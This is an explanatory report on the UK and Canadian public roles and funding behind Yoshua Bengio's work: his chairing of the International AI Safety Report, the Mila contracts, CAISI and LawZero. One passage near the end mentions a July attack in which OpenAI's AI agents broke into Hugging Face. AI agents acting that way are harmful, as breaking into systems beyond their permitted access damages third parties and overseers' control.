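# Government-backed roles for senior AI safety academics: the International AI Safety Report, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and related public funding

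## The bodies involved and the forms that state backing takes

AI safety research studies how AI systems could cause serious harm, whether through deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks, or by behaving in ways their developers never intended, and how to prevent it. Since November 2023, several governments have given established academics official posts, contracts and money for this work. The best-known of these academics is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. The UK government commissioned him to chair the International AI Safety Report (the Report), which reviews the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and how developers can reduce them. General-purpose AI means systems that can handle many kinds of task, such as the models behind chatbots. Canada supports university researchers through CIFAR, a research charity, and in September 2026 Canada and Germany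 announced funding for LawZero, a non-profit institute that Bengio founded.

### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio received his doctorate in computer science from McGill University in 1991, then did postdoctoral research at MIT and AT&T Bell Laboratories before joining the Université de Montréal in 1993. He became known for his work on deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks on data that underlies almost all current AI. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun.

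Canadian public money supported Yoshua Bengio's research long before he worked on AI safety. According to his website, he held a Canada Research Chair, a federally funded professorship, from 2000 to 2019. He was also lead applicant for a federal grant of C$93.6 million for 2016 to 2023, the largest the Université de Montréal had ever received. By his own account, he changed direction in 2023, when he recognised how fast private laboratories were moving towards AI with general human-level abilities.

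On 28 March 2025 Yoshua Bengio stepped down as scientific director of Mila, the Quebec AI Institute, which had grown out of a laboratory he founded in 1993. He became its "Founder and Scientific Advisor", a new position that Mila (2025) said would give him more time for safety research and international work on AI governance. He kept his professorship and his seat on Mila's scientific council. On 3 June 2025 he launched LawZero, which Mila had incubated. Mila also became its operating partner (LawZero, 2025).

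| Dates | Post |
|---|---|
| Since September 1993 | Faculty member, now full professor, at the Université de Montréal |
| 2000 to 2019 | Canada Research Chair |
| Since 2018 or 2019 (his own lists differ) | Canada CIFAR AI Chair |
| Until 28 March 2025 | Scientific director of Mila |
| Since November 2023 | Chair of the Report |
| Since 28 March 2025 | Founder and Scientific Advisor of Mila |
| Since June 2025 | Scientific director of LawZero; president at first, now co-president |

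Some biographies still give Yoshua Bengio his old title at Mila, which can mislead readers about whom a government is backing. When the UK appointed him in November 2023, he was a university professor who ran a large academic institute. He now also heads LawZero, which has its own technical programme and staff to pay. LawZero is developing what it calls Scientist AI, a system that would answer questions and make predictions but would not act in the world to pursue goals.

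### The Bletchley summit and the shared report

The UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, the governments present issued the Bletchley Declaration, which committed them to build a shared, evidence-based understanding of the risks of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models of the time. On the second day, 29 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to support an "international, independent and inclusive" scientific report, according to the UK's statement as chair of the summit, *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023).

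The writers had a narrow mandate to summarise existing research and point out where more was needed, without doing new research or making recommendations on policy or regulation. An Expert Advisory Panel, with representatives of the summit countries and other partners, would advise the chair, and the UK would supply the secretariat, the staff who organise drafting and review. The governments wanted the first version in time for the next summit, which left about half a year.

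That statement covers two separate decisions. Thirty governments agreed that the Report should exist, and the UK, as host, commissioned Bengio to chair it. Bengio made the same distinction at the time, saying in Mila's *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK* that he was "honoured to have been appointed by the UK Government". Later official descriptions combine the two decisions. In the January 2025 press release *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, UK officials wrote that more than 30 countries had mandated the Report and that the UN's climate reports had inspired it. The comparison with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which produces those reports, is only partly apt, because the panel is a standing institution whose member governments elect its chair, whereas the Report has so far depended on a secretariat that the UK agreed to run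 until the countries involved found it a permanent home.

The International AI Safety Report appears under other names in older documents. It was the "State of the Science" Report in the Bletchley statement and the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI when the interim version came out in May 2024. The full editions of January 2025 and February 2026 use the current name.

### The institutes that followed

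The UK also launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. UK AISI is a research organisation inside government. Its staff test leading AI models, sometimes before release, brief ministers and allied governments, and fund outside research. The institute says it has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It hosts the Report's secretariat, and Bengio, who chairs the Report, sits on its advisory board.

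Until 2026, UK AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which signed the Report's contracts. On 22 July 2026 the government announced that it would divide DSIT's work among other departments. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), responsibility for UK AISI moves to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister.

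Other countries set up their own institutes, and by November 2024 an International Network of AI Safety Institutes was planning its first meeting, in San Francisco. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and, like the UK institute, has dropped "safety" from its name. A new name does not necessarily mean new research, but the UK institute's emphasis did shift. *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), published by techUK, the trade association for British technology firms, describes a stronger focus on security risks, including those that affect national security.

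Canada launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) in Montreal on 12 November 2024. (The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the same initials but is a separate body.) Three organisations share its work. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department for industry and science policy, houses the institute and handles policy and international relations. The National Research Council, the federal government's own research organisation, carries out projects the government chooses, in areas such as cybersecurity. CIFAR runs the academic programme with C$27 million of federal money (Brooks, 2024, *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*).

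The legal instruments also differ. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, a briefing for ministers who face questions in Parliament, describes a memorandum of understanding with the National Research Council and a contribution agreement with CIFAR for "investigator-led" research, in which researchers propose what to study. For an academic, this is probably the most important feature of CAISI's design, because it determines whether government officials or scientists frame the research question.

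CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, dates from 1982. Its neural networks programme, which Hinton first led and Bengio later co-directed, supported deep learning when it was still unfashionable. In 2017 the federal government chose CIFAR to lead the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, the national plan for AI research. The strategy supports three institutes: Amii in Edmonton, the Vector Institute in Toronto, and Mila, a non-profit with more than 1,500 researchers. CIFAR is a charity, not a government agency, and its supporters include the governments of Canada, Alberta and Québec, foundations, companies and individual donors.

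### Five forms of backing

Government backing for a researcher can range from a letter of appointment to funding for an institute's running costs. Five forms recur in the cases below, and each gives an academic something different.

A government appointment as chair, adviser or panel member gives a person standing with other governments and companies, even if no research money comes with it. The UK's choice of Bengio to chair the Report is the clearest example. Appointments can also be short. In January 2025 the UK confirmed him as chair for that year only.

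Under a service contract, a department buys a defined piece of work from a supplier, usually an institution rather than the academic personally, and the supplier hires staff to deliver it. The department may invite competing bids or make a direct award, which means choosing a supplier without competition. DSIT has used service contracts for work on the Report. The academic gains a team, and the department can specify the product and the deadline.

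For a competitive grant, researchers propose projects, reviewers compare the proposals, and the winners receive money for a fixed period. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced grants to 60 projects under its Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems behave as their designers intend. The fund totalled £27 million, including contributions from outside partners. Very large grants can resemble an institute's basic funding. The C$93.6 million award that Bengio led in Montreal ran for about seven years, longer than many institutes can count on such funding.

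A research chair, such as the Canada CIFAR AI Chair, funds a particular researcher, covering salary or research costs and protecting time that would otherwise go to teaching and administration. Bengio's list of titles gives the value of his as C$1.25 million for 2018 to 2023, roughly C$250,000 a year. The funder selects a researcher and leaves the topic fairly open, so the holder can change subject without asking for new money. Bengio held his chair before he turned to safety and, according to Mila, still held it in 2025. Some public money therefore supports safety research although no official decided that it should.

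Core funding pays for an institution's permanent staff, premises and, in AI, computers, which can cost more than the staff. The federal contribution to Mila is one example. A much newer one is the commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany that LawZero (2026) announced, which is meant to pay for a larger research team, computing infrastructure and an office in Berlin. Core funding gives the academic in charge more freedom than any project grant, but it also leaves the institute more exposed if a later government loses interest, because there is a whole organisation to keep running.

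### Why it matters who pays

Philanthropic funders paid for much of the early research on AI safety. The largest has been Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025 and has ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to work out where money and effort do the most good. Many effective altruists count advanced AI among the gravest threats to humanity. LawZero also began with philanthropic support, and its first donors included Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Sciences and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Bloomberg Tax's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025) put the initial backing at US$30 million. The World Economic Forum's *Yoshua Bengio*, a more recent profile, lists the Gates Foundation and Founders Pledge among its supporters.

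Sceptics of the field can reasonably complain about this history even if donors never dictate results. If most of the money comes from people who already believe that AI could be catastrophic, researchers who share that belief will tend to get funded and stay, while others drift into different work. A ministry was not founded on that belief, and it answers to a parliament and to auditors. People on both sides of the argument therefore see public money as a sign of independence, which is why it matters when a government backs a safety researcher's work.

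It is less clear how much state backing means, because governments have their own aims. At its launch LawZero described its non-profit status as protection from both "market and government pressures". Fifteen months later it accepted public money that Canadian and German ministers justified largely by national sovereignty, jobs and domestic technical capacity. Those aims may suit safety research, but they are not the same as a disinterested wish to know how dangerous AI is. Public money also does not always replace private money. CIFAR and the Alignment Project take both, so it is often useful to ask which source funded a particular programme.

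Bengio also sits on UK AISI's advisory board and, according to his website, has co-chaired Canada's Advisory Council on AI since 2019. Neither post shows that he had any part in a decision to appoint or fund him. But when the British or Canadian government backs him, it is choosing an adviser it already knew well, so its choice is weaker evidence of an outside judgement than the same choice by a government that had never worked with him.

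## The chair of the International AI Safety Report: his appointment and the UK contracts

UK ministers appointed Bengio personally as chair, and DSIT paid Mila, the institute he founded, to employ the people who wrote the Report. Most of the public detail comes from procurement notices, which UK departments publish when they award contracts.

### A direct ministerial appointment

The UK chose Bengio as chair. Hemmadi (2023), in *Montreal’s Bengio to lead international effort to study frontier AI*, reported that François-Philippe Champagne, then Canada's innovation minister, cited the appointment as an example of Canada's leading role in AI governance.

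DSIT's *International Resource* (2025), a notice published in April 2025, describes Bengio as "a direct Ministerial Appointment". A minister makes such an appointment personally, without the open competition that fills most senior posts on UK public bodies. This lets the government recruit someone of Bengio's reputation on a tight deadline, but it also means that nobody outside government can compare him with other candidates.

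The appointment ran for 2024/25, and the Secretary of State agreed to extend it by 12 months so that Bengio could deliver the 2025/26 edition. A Conservative government had chosen him, and the Labour government kept him on. Kyle (2025), the Labour science secretary, sent the first full edition to the House of Commons science committee in January 2025, calling it "a landmark moment for international collaboration on AI safety".

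According to the same notice, Bengio oversees the Report's delivery and decides its final scope. He selects the writers and senior advisers, manages the drafting, reviews the text and convenes the Expert Advisory Panel. He also leads the promotion of the Report to policymakers, at summits and conferences, and in the media.

For a review of existing research, the power to set the scope and pick the writers probably matters most. Someone who thinks AI could escape human control will summarise the same literature differently from someone who thinks the fear is overblown, and the scope determines how much room each risk gets. However, countries and international organisations, not Bengio, nominate the Panel's members, who gave him "technical feedback only", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The UK government (2025) said when it published the first full edition that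 he and the Panel also agreed the principles and procedures for the work. DSIT kept control of the money, and the minister decided how long he served.

Promoting the Report is the part of the chair's job that is hardest to combine with the rest. The Report makes no policy recommendations, but Bengio had repeatedly warned of catastrophic risks and called on governments to act, as Hemmadi noted in 2023. When he launched the 2026 edition in an interview with the AI news site Transformer (2026), he argued for an international agreement on AI, speaking as a researcher and not as chair. He was right to separate the two roles, though some readers of a launch-day interview will not. The government also helps with publicity. The press release for the November 2025 update, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*,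 lists media contacts at both Mila and DSIT.

### What the UK paid

Three published contracts cover the production of the Report.

| Work | Supplier | Value | Dates | How the UK chose the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First full edition and "an interim publication" | Mila | £200,000 | Concluded 16 August 2024 | Direct award |
| 2025/26 edition | Mila | £720,000 | 3 June 2025 to 31 March 2026 | Direct award |
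| Translation of the 2025/26 edition | Acolad UK Limited | Up to £62,820 | 18 September 2025 to 27 February 2026 | Order under an existing framework agreement |

The 2024 figure comes from *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial, 2024), a notice from the purchasing team that served both DSIT and the energy department. DSIT confirmed the £720,000 in an award notice of 19 May 2025 and published the translation contract that October (DSIT, 2025).

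Together the contracts come to £982,820, of which £920,000 was for Mila. That is just under 1 per cent of the initial £100 million that the government committed in 2023 to the task force that became UK AISI. The two contracts for the 2025/26 edition add up to £782,820, about 1.2 per cent of the £66 million that UK AISI now gives as its annual budget. The total for all the contracts is small for a document that more than 30 countries and international bodies help to review, but it leaves out several costs, including that of the civil servants who run the secretariat.

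Mila's payment more than tripled between the two contracts. DSIT did not explain the increase, but the later contract covered more work. During its term, the team published the full edition of February 2026 and two Key Updates, shorter reports issued in October and November 2025 because the field was moving too fast for one annual volume. DSIT also said Mila's task was to "source, onboard, contract, employ and pay" everyone needed to deliver the Report. The £200,000 may not have covered the full cost of the earlier work.

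The 2026 edition names 33 writers, including its two lead writers. An even split of £720,000 would give each about £21,800, but that average overstates what a typical writer earned.

The contract paid for more than writing. DSIT listed graphic designers, language reviewers, proofreaders and a copyeditor among the people Mila would hire, and Mila presumably had administrative costs of its own. The amount of work also varied widely between writers. Mila's *Call for applications* (2024) advertised for people to draft one or more sections of the interim version, each one to ten pages long. Mila estimated that this would take one to two weeks of full-time work. If the average were the fee for that work, it would be roughly £2,200 to £4,400 a day, which is not plausible for a job open to early-career researchers. Tiancheng Hu, who co-wrote the 2026 report's section on current capabilities, was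 a PhD student at the University of Cambridge.

The lead writers and the staff who managed the drafting worked on the whole text, so they probably received a much larger share of the money than the section writers. Mila has not published a breakdown, and the notices do not include one. The £21,800 is therefore best read as the cost to the UK per named writer, not anyone's pay.

### Why DSIT chose Mila without competition

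Public bodies normally invite competing bids because this helps to establish what a service should cost, gives unfamiliar suppliers a chance, and makes it harder for officials to favour people they know. DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial did not do so for the August 2024 contract. It wrote in the notice that the services "can only be supplied by MILA owing to technical reasons", but did not say what those reasons were. It relied on an exception in the Public Contracts Regulations 2015, which applied only if no reasonable alternative existed and the buyer had not artificially narrowed its requirements to exclude competitors.

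By 2025, new rules under the Procurement Act 2023 normally required a department planning a direct award to publish its reasons before signing the contract. DSIT published its reasons on 23 April 2025 and confirmed the award on 19 May. A standstill period, during which other suppliers could challenge the decision, then ran until 29 May. DSIT described Bengio's powers publicly largely because it had to justify the contract.

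DSIT's main argument in the notice was that the writers had to be "accountable to him as Chair". It wrote that hiring them through Mila, "Yoshua's organisation", "creates a direct link between them and the Report's chair", and that no other organisation could provide this link. It added that the work required a supplier with enough technical knowledge to find and recruit specialists, and that Mila had "the largest concentration of deep learning academic researchers".

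The accountability argument has some merit, because a chair who has to answer for a text needs to be able to direct the people who draft it and replace them if they do poor work. Employing the writers outside the British government also gave other countries less reason to treat the Report as a British document, an advantage DSIT did not mention.

A university or a specialist recruitment firm, instead of Mila, could have hired the writers under a contract that required them to take instructions from Bengio. His appointment gave him the authority to select the writing group and manage the drafting, whoever employed its members.

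The timing further weakens the argument. Bengio had stepped down as Mila's scientific director almost four weeks before DSIT published a notice that called him its "Director". He still advised the institute, but he no longer ran the organisation that was going to employ the writers, so "Yoshua's organisation" was already a loose description. It became less accurate in June 2025, when he launched LawZero. In its press release for the second edition, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report lists his title at LawZero before his title at Mila. If the UK applied the same reasoning to a third edition, it could choose LawZero, which has its own technical programme to defend and raises money on the strength of it.

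The arguments about expertise and accountability are in some tension. If Bengio picks the writers, the supplier mostly has to draw up contracts and pay people, so its scientific strength matters less. Mila could also use writers from outside the institute. It had advertised for writers on the interim version, and the 2026 writing group included people from other institutions, such as Hu.

Practical considerations may have been the better justification. One legal ground DSIT gave was that the contract extended or partly replaced existing services. Mila had already helped to deliver the interim and first full editions, and the next was due in time for India's February 2026 summit. A new supplier would have had about eight months to build a team. For a contract this small, the delay and expense of a full competition might have outweighed any saving.

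The lack of competition matters most for the price. The fee rose from £200,000 to £720,000, and DSIT had no rival bid to help show whether the increase was reasonable. For translation, DSIT placed the order under a framework agreement, a standing arrangement with suppliers who have already accepted the government's terms. It set a deadline of 4 August 2025, which suggests that more than one firm could bid. Translation is easier to specify than a scientific review, so the contrast does not prove that the Mila contract needed a competition, but it does show that DSIT was willing to use a more open route where it thought one was available.

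Bengio also has a potential conflict of interest. He chairs the Report, founded the institute that the UK paid to staff it, and sits on the advisory board of UK AISI, on whose behalf DSIT bought the service. DSIT confirmed in the April notice that it had prepared a conflicts assessment, but the notice gives only the word "Yes" and does not include the assessment. None of this is evidence of impropriety, and the expert a government wants is often connected to the best-placed supplier. Without the assessment, though, outsiders have to rely on DSIT's judgement that the connections were acceptable.

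### Costs with no public figure

No one has clearly explained how the interim report was funded. Mila advertised for writers on 16 February 2024, and DSIT (2024) published the report on 17 May. The description of the contract with Mila includes "an interim publication", but the contract is dated 16 August, three months after that publication.

The simplest explanation is that the UK and Mila agreed terms informally, Mila covered the early costs, and the August contract reimbursed it. Another is that Mila or its other funders paid for the interim version outright, and the notice described the whole project for completeness. There could also have been a smaller agreement that left no public notice. The AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, confirms that the institute provided the secretariat, but that would explain only how the civil servants were paid, not the writers.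 No earlier contract with Mila seems to be on the public record. In any case, Mila had asked researchers to start work before any contract to pay them was published.

It is also unclear whether the UK pays Bengio. Neither of DSIT's 2025 notices contains a fee for the chair, and he is not among the kinds of staff that DSIT expected Mila to hire. There appears to be no parliamentary answer on the subject, and the ministerial letter to the Commons committee does not cover it. He may have a separate agreement with the government or work unpaid. If he is unpaid, his university and his Canadian research chair in effect cover his time, so Canada is subsidising a report that the UK commissioned. Pay also matters for judging his independence, because an unpaid chair has less to lose from displeasing the minister who renews his term but needs an employer willing to spare him.

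The secretariat is probably the largest missing cost. The second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists 13 secretariat staff, eight at UK AISI and five at Mila. UK AISI has not published what its eight cost, and the figure can't be inferred from the institute's total budget. As a rough illustration, if the eight each spent half their time on the Report and cost the government £80,000 a year in salary and overheads, the bill would be £320,000 a year, more than the 2024 contract with Mila. Some may work on it full time and others only occasionally, so the real figure could be well above or below that.

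It is unclear from the notices whether the £720,000 includes the salaries of the five staff at Mila. If it does, even less of the money was available for writers. If it does not, Mila is paying them from its other income, which includes Canadian federal money. In either case, the Report cost at least £982,820, and the total is likely to be well over £1 million.

### After March 2026

The second contract with Mila ended on 31 March 2026, eight weeks after the second full edition came out. Bengio's extension had been to deliver that edition. By mid-October 2026 there was no public sign of a new contract, a new term for him or anyone else as chair, or a date for a third edition.

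This does not show that the Report has ended, because public paperwork has followed the work before, as it did with the interim version. In January 2025 the government announced that Bengio would stay on for the year, but the contract did not begin until June, more than four months after the first full edition. A contract on the same timetable would, however, have started in June 2026. In September 2026, when the Kenyan newspaper The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns* covered a presentation at Daystar University, the edition presented was still the February one.

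The UK has undertaken to supply the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a permanent home, with no fixed end date. They might choose the United Nations, whose own scientific panel on AI, co-chaired by Bengio, published a first report in July 2026, according to L'Express' *Rapport de l'ONU sur l'IA*. No decision to move the Report there is public. The undertaking covers only the secretariat and does not oblige the UK to pay for writers or to reappoint the chair.

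Andy Burnham abolished DSIT, the department that had managed all this, on his first day as prime minister. UK AISI's move to the Cabinet Office does not settle who is responsible for the Report, which the Cabinet Office did not mention in its summary of the changes. The Report probably moves with UK AISI, because the secretariat's British staff work there. No contract with Mila was running in July, so there was none to transfer. The handover may still have been incomplete on 12 October 2026, when UK AISI's website described the institute as a directorate of DSIT.

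The Report could do well under the new arrangement. The Cabinet Office is closer to the prime minister than DSIT was, and it now has an AI Taskforce to drive the government's overall strategy. Kanishka Narayan, who welcomed the second edition as AI minister in February 2026, has kept the AI brief and now attends cabinet. He divides his time between the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. If a third edition needs a minister's decision, that minister will probably already know the Report.

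*Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, an article in the British business magazine Raconteur, included a warning from Ian Hogarth, the chair of UK AISI, that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations. Losing even two or three people would weaken a team of eight. The article also cited an estimate by the Institute for Government, a think tank, that creating a new department costs at least £15 million upfront. That is about 15 times the combined value of the three published contracts for the Report, so money alone is unlikely to decide its future.

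In September 2026 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to Narayan (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026), pressing him on the July attack in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and on whether voluntary commitments by AI companies were still enough. The committee did not ask about the Report, although Kyle had sent it the first full edition 20 months earlier. On 13 October the UK and Canada renewed their agreement on AI security, promising to share information on AI risks and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). The announcement does not mention the Report, whose secretariat is already divided between London and Montreal.

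## Who writes the International AI Safety Report and who controls what it says

Under the principles and procedures that the UK government published on 1 February 2024, Bengio, as chair, takes advice from the Expert Advisory Panel but makes the final decision on the Report's scope, writers and content, including "wording in the final version".

The secretariat has less authority, but it sees more of the process than any government on the Panel. Its staff, who work at UK AISI and Mila, advise Bengio on whom to recruit, collect the Panel's comments and coordinate the resulting edits. British civil servants can therefore see what other governments' nominees object to, but they can't decide how to handle the objections.

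These rules formally cover only the interim version and the first full edition, and the UK intended to review them before any later one. Officials updated their *International AI Safety Report* notice in July 2025, while the second edition was under way, but only to change the list of Panel members. The 2026 edition describes a similar process, so the 2024 rules are probably still a good guide.

### From planning to final text

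Planning for the 2026 edition began in February 2025, about four months before the contract that paid for it started. Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, a German think tank, and Sören Mindermann of Mila advised the chair until July, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Privitera had been lead writer of the first edition and Mindermann its scientific lead.

Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of Inria, France's national research institute for computing, led the writing. They worked with three chapter leads, four core writers and a wider group of 24. Outside specialists read the early drafts. The team then sent a consolidated draft to the Panel, to 24 senior advisers, and to companies and civil society groups.

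The senior advisers disagree about how dangerous AI is. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, have warned for years that people could lose control of it. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton expects AI to change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan's frequent co-author, helped write both full editions.

Thirty civil society organisations and 18 companies reviewed the 2026 draft, up from 19 and 14 for the first edition in 2025. The companies include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, whose products the Report assesses. OpenAI joined the list in 2026. Zhipu, the only Chinese company among the 2025 reviewers, is not on the 2026 list.

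Five of the 30 civil society reviewers also employed someone on the writing team: the Alan Turing Institute, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and SaferAI. Some of the outside review therefore came from the writers' own colleagues. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and it doesn't make the reviews worthless.

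The chair and the writers then considered the comments and used them "where appropriate". A reader can't tell from the finished text which comments changed it. Nobody outside the process would know if the writers had softened a sentence about OpenAI's models at the company's request. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change handles this better because it publishes reviewers' comments with the authors' replies.

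The 2024 rules require the Panel to meet at least twice for each report, and the chair and secretariat try to bring the members to a consensus. If they fail, the chair decides, so a government's nominee can't block any of the text. Members who still object after seeing the near-final version can ask for a footnote or an appendix in the published report that records their view.

### Independence on paper

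Bengio and colleagues write that the independent writing team, led by the chair, "jointly had full discretion over" the Report's content, and that the chair "has ultimate responsibility" for the Report. In the disclaimer they add that it "does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair", of any contributor or of any government that supported it.

The word "necessarily" is new; the disclaimers in the January 2025 edition and the October 2025 Key Update by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, said simply that the text did not represent the chair's views. The newer wording is easier to believe, since someone who controls the final text is unlikely to publish much that he thinks is wrong. Joint discretion can coexist with a chair's final say if he rarely uses it, but there is no public account of how often Bengio has overruled his writers.

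In his foreword to the January 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio thanked the UK for agreeing that the scientists should have "complete independence". Officials went further on the UK government's web page for this first edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), writing, "There was no industry or government influence over the content." They also praised the "valuable input" of industry reviewers and said the writers had included feedback where needed. Taken literally, the two statements conflict. It is more defensible to say that no company or government could insist on a change.

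The British state owns the Report's copyright. The 2026 edition carries the notice "Crown owned 2026", and the 2025 edition has a number in DSIT's research series. This is an odd arrangement for a document that 29 countries helped to review, but it gave ministers no formal say over the wording. It also restricts very little in practice, because the Open Government Licence lets anyone copy and adapt the text if they credit the source. A new host could build on the existing editions without asking the UK government for permission if the participating countries moved the Report.

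### Who employs the writers

Bengio and colleagues list an employer beside each writer's name. Sorting the 33 names by employer, and doing the same for the 30 people who led or wrote the first full edition, gives these totals:

| Employer | 2026: lead writers, chapter leads and core writers | 2026: wider writing group | 2026 total | 2025 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and public research institutes | 6 | 13 | 19 | 20 |
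| Non-profits and other organisations | 2 | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Independent | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| All writers | 9 | 24 | 33 | 30 |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Mila is legally a non-profit, but it is counted here as a public institute because its core funding comes partly from the Canadian government. Universities and public institutes employed two-thirds of the writers in 2025 and a little under three-fifths in 2026. Reclassifying Mila would move two writers in 2025 and one in 2026, and both shares would still be more than half.

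The 12 people in the middle row worked for 11 organisations. Two were at Forethought, and the others were at Apollo Research, the Carnegie Endowment, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Concordia AI, Demos, Epoch AI, the KIRA Center, SaferAI and Telic Research. Apollo tests AI models for dangerous behaviour and Epoch collects data on AI progress, while Carnegie and Demos are general think tanks that cover AI among many other subjects.

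Philanthropic funders have probably supported some of these organisations, as they did much early AI safety research. The contributors' pages don't show which ones, because they list writers' employers but not who paid for their time. The count of 12 is also a poor measure of philanthropic support, because university researchers can hold grants from the same foundations, and a think tank may be funded mostly by government contracts or by donors with no interest in AI.

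The UK's 2024 principles call for openness about "the interests of those contributing to outputs". Listing employers partly meets that standard. Adding a line on each writer's main sources of funding would take little effort and would help the Report as much as its critics. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleged that the UN's scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. That allegation concerns the UN panel and not the Report, but people could ask about similar ties in any group of experts in this field.

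The writers' employers show how much the Report relies on institutions that the UK neither created nor runs. DSIT paid Mila to hire writers for this project, but universities, think tanks and their funders had already supported the writers' expertise for years. This does not show that any donor influenced the text, since the writers answered to Bengio and many other people read their drafts.

Most of the writers were not senior academics either. Tiancheng Hu, for example, was a PhD student. Most of the established professors are senior advisers, who comment on a draft written mostly by younger researchers. State backing gives Bengio authority over the Report and gives many of the others a short piece of paid work and a credit.

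The writers also come from fewer places than the reviewers. Almost all of them work in Europe or North America, with the clear exception of Concordia AI, based in Beijing. China is better represented at the review stage, through its Panel member, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and two senior advisers at Tsinghua University.

### The Panel and the missing American

Thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated members of the Panel for the 2025 edition. The list for 2026 is the same except that it does not include the United States.

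Bengio and colleagues do not draw attention to the change. They refer to representatives from "over 30 countries and international organisations", which is correct because 29 countries and three organisations make 32 members, but a reader could easily take it to mean more than 30 countries. The summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* on Bengio's website gives the number of countries as 29.

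The United States seems to have left late in the process. When the UK updated its *International AI Safety Report* panel list on 4 July 2025, the American member was Abby Warren, a lawyer at the Department of Commerce, who had replaced her colleague Saif Khan. The second Key Update, published that November, still described a Panel of 30 countries. When the full edition came out in February 2026, Bengio confirmed that the US had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version.

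He gave no reason, and the Department of Commerce did not explain the decision at the time. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) quoted Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, telling the summit in Delhi two weeks later, "We totally reject global governance of AI." His remark gives a sense of the administration's general attitude, but it would be a mistake to treat it as the reason for the decision, because the Report sets no rules and he was speaking ahead of a statement by the leaders at the summit.

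The US government no longer backs the Report, which mostly hurts the Report's standing, because American expertise remained. Some of the writers worked at Stanford, Harvard, MIT and several other US universities, and the largest US developers reviewed the draft. But the Report is meant to give governments a shared account of the evidence, and the US government has the most influence over leading AI companies.

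Other countries changed their nominees without leaving. Australia's member for the first edition was Bronwyn Fox of the University of New South Wales. By July 2025 the seat was vacant, and Liming Zhu of CSIRO, the national science agency, filled it for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

The Panel is less purely scientific than its name suggests. At least 18 of the 31 people on the UK's July 2025 list worked for governments, state agencies or international organisations. Japan nominated a senior executive at Sony. The British member was the chief scientific adviser at DSIT, which was paying for the Report. Officials can be good scientists, and several on the list are, but a ministry's comments may mix technical and political points, so it is important that the Panel can only advise.

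### Why the 2026 edition covers fewer risks

The first full edition covered a wide range of harms, from biological weapons to copyright infringement. For the second, Bengio limited the Report to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The table gives a rough measure of the change, using the contents pages to count how many pages each risk received in its own section.

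| Risk | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Fake content, scams and other crime | 5 | 5 |
| Influence and manipulation | 5 | 7 |
| Cyberattacks | 7 | 7 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 9 | 7 |
| Unreliable systems | 4 | 5 |
| Loss of control | 10 | 8 |
| Jobs and wages | 9 | 5 |
| Human autonomy | No section | 7 |
| Bias | 8 | No section |
| Global divide in AI research | 4 | No section |
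| Market concentration | 5 | No section |
| Environment | 11 | No section |
| Privacy | 5 | No section |
| Copyright | 5 | No section |
| Total | 87 | 51 |

The six topics that lost their sections had filled 38 of the 87 pages. They may still come up in other parts of the 2026 edition, but a minister who wants to know about AI's energy use, for example, will no longer find a section on it.

Bengio argued in his foreword that rigorous analysis is most useful where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower Report would complement other work, including that of the UN's panel. Bengio and colleagues also point to the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments stressed the particular risks at the frontier of AI. The Declaration is weak support for narrowing the scope, as they more or less acknowledge, because the same governments also recognised AI's effects on human rights, fairness and privacy,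 so it would have justified either scope.

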